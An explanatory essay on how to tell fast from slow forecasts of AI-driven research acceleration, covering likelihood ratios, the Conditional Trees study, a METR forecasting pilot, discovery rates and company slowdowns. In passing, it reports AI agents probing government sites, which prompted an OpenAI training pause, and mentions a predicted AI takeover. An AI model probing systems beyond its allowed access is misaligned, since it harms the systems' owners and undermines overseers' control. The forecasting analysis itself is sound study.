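Two sides can decide in advance how much a result should count only if they give different probabilities for the same observation. In a hypothetical example, auditors might find by the end of 2027 that progress at two AI companies is three times as fast as it was in 2024 and 2025. A fast forecaster gives that finding a probability of 0.5, and a slow forecaster gives it 0.05. A reader who is undecided between them gives the fast forecast a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7.

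- If the auditors find the acceleration, the odds become 3/7 × 0.5/0.05 = 4.3, which is a probability of 81%.
- If they don't find it, the odds become 3/7 × 0.5/0.95 = 0.23, which is 18%.

The finding would raise the reader's estimate by 51 percentage points, while its absence would lower it by only 12. This asymmetry is correct because the reader gives the finding only an 18.5% chance, so the possible rise and fall balance when weighted by their probabilities.

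Both forecasters have to state their probabilities of an acceleration beforehand, because a forecaster who misreports them afterward can make the result look like weak evidence. A reader might start with a 30% probability that the fast forecast is right. If no acceleration appears and the fast forecaster then claims to have given it only a 10% chance, the reader's probability falls only to 29%. If an acceleration does appear and the slow forecaster claims to have given it a 40% chance, the reader's probability rises only to 35%.

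### Finding questions that would change minds

Popular forecasting questions are often about events that matter in themselves, but the answers may not change anyone's mind about anything else. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for more informative questions by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. Some of these events depended on earlier ones, which gives the method its name.

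The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stop at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how much it would change their view of the extinction risk.

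McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far the answer would move a forecaster's belief on average. A question scores well only if its answer has a reasonable chance of changing the forecaster's mind. In the example of the auditors, the reader's estimate would move by an average of 19 points. An event with a probability of 1% under the fast forecast and 0.01% under the slow one would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 98%, but it is so unlikely that the average movement is only 0.4 points.

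The researchers compared 13 of their interview questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

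These rankings don't apply to forecasts of rapid capability gain, because the superforecasters were rating evidence about extinction. A disaster could make AI look more dangerous without being evidence that it improves faster. The third-best question, about revenue from deep learning, is probably more relevant to how fast AI improves. Superforecasters also learned less than experts from questions about whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions, so the same answer might persuade one group and not the other.

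The ninefold figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight raters, who had to make difficult forecasts very quickly. It also reflects what people think would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the 2030 questions resolve, whether the forecasters change their views as they predicted.

### The pilot on a threefold acceleration

In its 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The participants then made new estimates assuming that AI had achieved certain results.

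| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Not significantly informative | Not significantly informative |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | Some much more sceptical |

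The groups would learn little from RE-Bench because many already expected AI to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027. They would learn more from the month-long projects, and METR concluded that this result would resolve most of their disagreement.

Success at month-long projects would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, mainly by raising the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%. If each median were one person's forecast, that rise would imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' change would imply a ratio of almost exactly 1. Such success would be only weak evidence for a fast forecast, because both groups would still give a threefold acceleration only about a one-in-five chance.

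The sample was also small and unusual, with only one expert holding a doctorate in computer science, and METR saw signs that some participants had interpreted the definitions differently. Because effective compute includes hardware, a large enough increase in spending on chips could meet the question's criteria without any feedback from AI. Both groups thought such an increase unlikely and expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

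Even a confirmed acceleration would leave much of the dispute between experts and superforecasters unresolved. METR asked both groups about extreme events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but this did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were divided about that and doubted that AGI would overcome physical barriers so quickly.

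### What each side should expect

Few forecasters have given probabilities for observations that would separate the two sides. Some have published dates or descriptions, but other expectations have to be inferred from their wider views. In this table, "published" means the named forecasters have stated the expectation, and "inferred" means it follows from the general position, though nobody may have committed to it.

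| Observation | If the fast forecast is right | If the slow forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration factor at several developers, with compute growth unchanged | Reaches three at two or more companies by the end of 2027 (inferred) | Stays below two at most companies, or falls back towards one (inferred) |
| Research done without human intervention | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, without a slowdown (published, Lifland and colleagues) | AI's role in research grows gradually (published, Narayanan and Kapoor) |
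| 80% time horizon on new, long tasks | At least 100 hours by the end of 2027 (inferred) | Eight hours in 2030 (published, median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel) |
| Returns to extra research effort | Doubling cumulative research more than doubles software efficiency, even with fixed computing power (inferred) | Feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself (published, Naam) |
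| Output outside AI companies | Discoveries speed up in many fields, including the design of algorithms (inferred) | Economic effects take decades (published, Narayanan and Kapoor) |

The first observation must cover several developers because one company can speed up by adopting its rivals' methods. Compute growth must also stay unchanged, because faster spending can speed up progress too. Todd would watch Anthropic's capability index more closely than Epoch's, since Anthropic's probably includes more of the programming work that could start a feedback loop. But Anthropic's index alone can't show whether the whole industry is accelerating.

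A lasting acceleration would also help rule out a rival explanation. The forum commenter popst suggests that progress has sped up only temporarily, as companies expand expensive new training methods from a very small base. He points out that Epoch's index accelerated at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. That is a good objection to attributing the 2024 acceleration to AI, but a weaker one to METR's estimate for Anthropic, whose reference period began in March 2024 and so already contains some of that faster progress. If popst is right about the newer acceleration too, it should fade.

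Some published expectations for research without human intervention lie between the two sides. METR's *Notes* lists a simple February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. A year without a superhuman AI researcher would count against the November forecast for 2027 but hardly at all against Kwa's model. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, though this target doesn't give a probability of success.

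The 100-hour figure for time horizons assumes that the 80% horizon doubles every four months from the 3.1 hours METR measured in May 2026, which gives five doublings by the end of 2027. Someone with a slow forecast could also expect that growth rate for a year or two, so reaching 100 hours would mainly refute the panel's forecast of slower growth. Doubling times that kept getting shorter would be better evidence of a feedback loop.

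Time horizons and research speed may also diverge. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* projected that horizons would reach about six months in early 2028 if progress continued at its current pace, and that this would probably be enough to double the speed of AI companies' research. More than a year before that date, METR estimated that research at Anthropic had already sped up by about that much. Someone waiting for six-month horizons as the first sign of acceleration could therefore miss it.

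### Discoveries outside the laboratories

Public records of discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on AI companies' own figures. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the rate of discovery before and after January 2026 in software security, mathematics and algorithms.

Security showed the clearest change. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 up to 5 August. METR could confirm that AI had discovered 18 of the 39. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew far more slowly. This may mean that many of the newly found vulnerabilities matter less, or that attackers take months to use them.

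Mathematics probably accelerated too, although counting papers is a poor way to measure it. Researchers submitted 377 combinatorics papers to the main online archive in January 2026 and 743 in July. METR also found three problems on well-known lists that people had solved with AI during the year, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. It examined seven measures over time, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI had set some individual records, and METR found it puzzling that the overall rate of progress hadn't changed.

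Unchanged public records count somewhat against a fast forecast, but companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. At least one company also limits what outsiders can do with its public models. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, quoted by METR, describes measures to make the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. If unchanged public records had a 60% chance under the fast forecast and an 80% chance under the slow one, observing them would lower the probability of the fast forecast from 30% to 24%.

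### When a predicted date passes

If a forecaster gives each of several events a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, about half of them should miss it, so one missed date is only weak evidence against the forecaster. For example, if a reader has 30% belief in a fast forecast that gave an event a 50% chance, and 70% belief in a slow forecast that gave it 5%, a miss should lower the reader's belief in the fast forecast to about 18%.

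| Fast forecaster's probability for the event by that date | Reader's belief after a miss |
|---|---|
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 4% |

Several misses are stronger evidence than one. If four independent events that the fast forecaster gave 50% and the slow forecaster 5% all failed to happen, the reader's probability for the fast forecast would fall from 30% to about 3%. Four successive dates predicted for the same event are not independent, though, because one mistaken assumption could explain all four misses.

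Many predictions don't include a probability. Zvi would find it "surprising to me but not shocking" if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. That could mean a 10% chance or a 30% chance, and a reader should respond differently in each case. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months, which nobody can score because "potential" doesn't specify a probability.

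Intermediate predictions help show why a forecast missed its date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to state Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough that events could refute it. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but wishes the company had also said what should happen along the way. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, such predictions could show whether progress was a few months late or never close.

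### What could prevent a verdict

Secrecy makes an apparent lack of progress harder to interpret. Zvi noted, for example, that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are counted. Suppose the public had only a 60% chance of learning about a threefold acceleration if one occurred. Hearing about one would still raise a reader's estimate that the fast forecast is right from 30% to 81%, but hearing nothing would lower it only to 24%, rather than the 18% that would apply if the public were certain to find out.

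Saturated tests can hide an acceleration, and high scores can overstate what AI can do. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of real software projects would reject about half of recent AI agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Definitions can change after the result is known. The Indian Express describes recursive self-improvement as AI designing and developing its successor without human intervention. By that standard, a sceptic could deny that it had happened as long as one person still approved each training run, even if AI did everything else. Any model that helps build the next one could be cited by an enthusiast as evidence that it had already begun. A measured acceleration factor is harder to reinterpret, but only if both sides agree on the benchmark and the reference period first.

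Deliberate slowdowns are the hardest problem in testing a fast forecast because they change the event being forecast. A substantial slowdown would leave the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 untested.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show why the size of a slowdown matters. The company paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A two-week pause can't explain why a forecast is a year late, but a long pause at several leading companies could.

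A fast forecast can still be partly tested if some companies slow down. Measurements taken before the slowdown still show whether research was accelerating, and progress at companies that don't take part can still be compared with the forecast. Companies may also be more likely to slow down if their internal results alarm them, so a slowdown could be slight evidence that progress had been fast, even though it prevents anyone from seeing whether the forecast date was right.

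### What companies and forecasters could publish

Outside reviewers can help when companies won't publish their data. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR described receiving a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark every conclusion that drew on private evidence. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they can tell which conclusions depend on that trust.

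Regular measurements at several companies, using the same method each time, would be more useful than a single assessment. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company's forthcoming analysis would cover where it stands against its own scaling policy. If Anthropic also stated the acceleration it expected over the next six months, outsiders could later compare that forecast with the result. Companies worried about revealing their methods could publish the overall figure without explaining what caused it.

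Better experiments are also possible. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its research notes, describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Because nobody had to work without AI, this design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial with programmers. It measures only how much more one model helps than another on a task with an easily checked result, but repeating it with each new model could show whether the gains are getting larger.

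Forecasters can commit to a test publicly without waiting for the companies. A useful statement would specify the measure, the reference period, the number of companies, the deadline and who decides the result. It would also cover how long a pause must last to cancel the test and what happens if the necessary data stay secret. Each side would then give a probability that it could not change after seeing the result.
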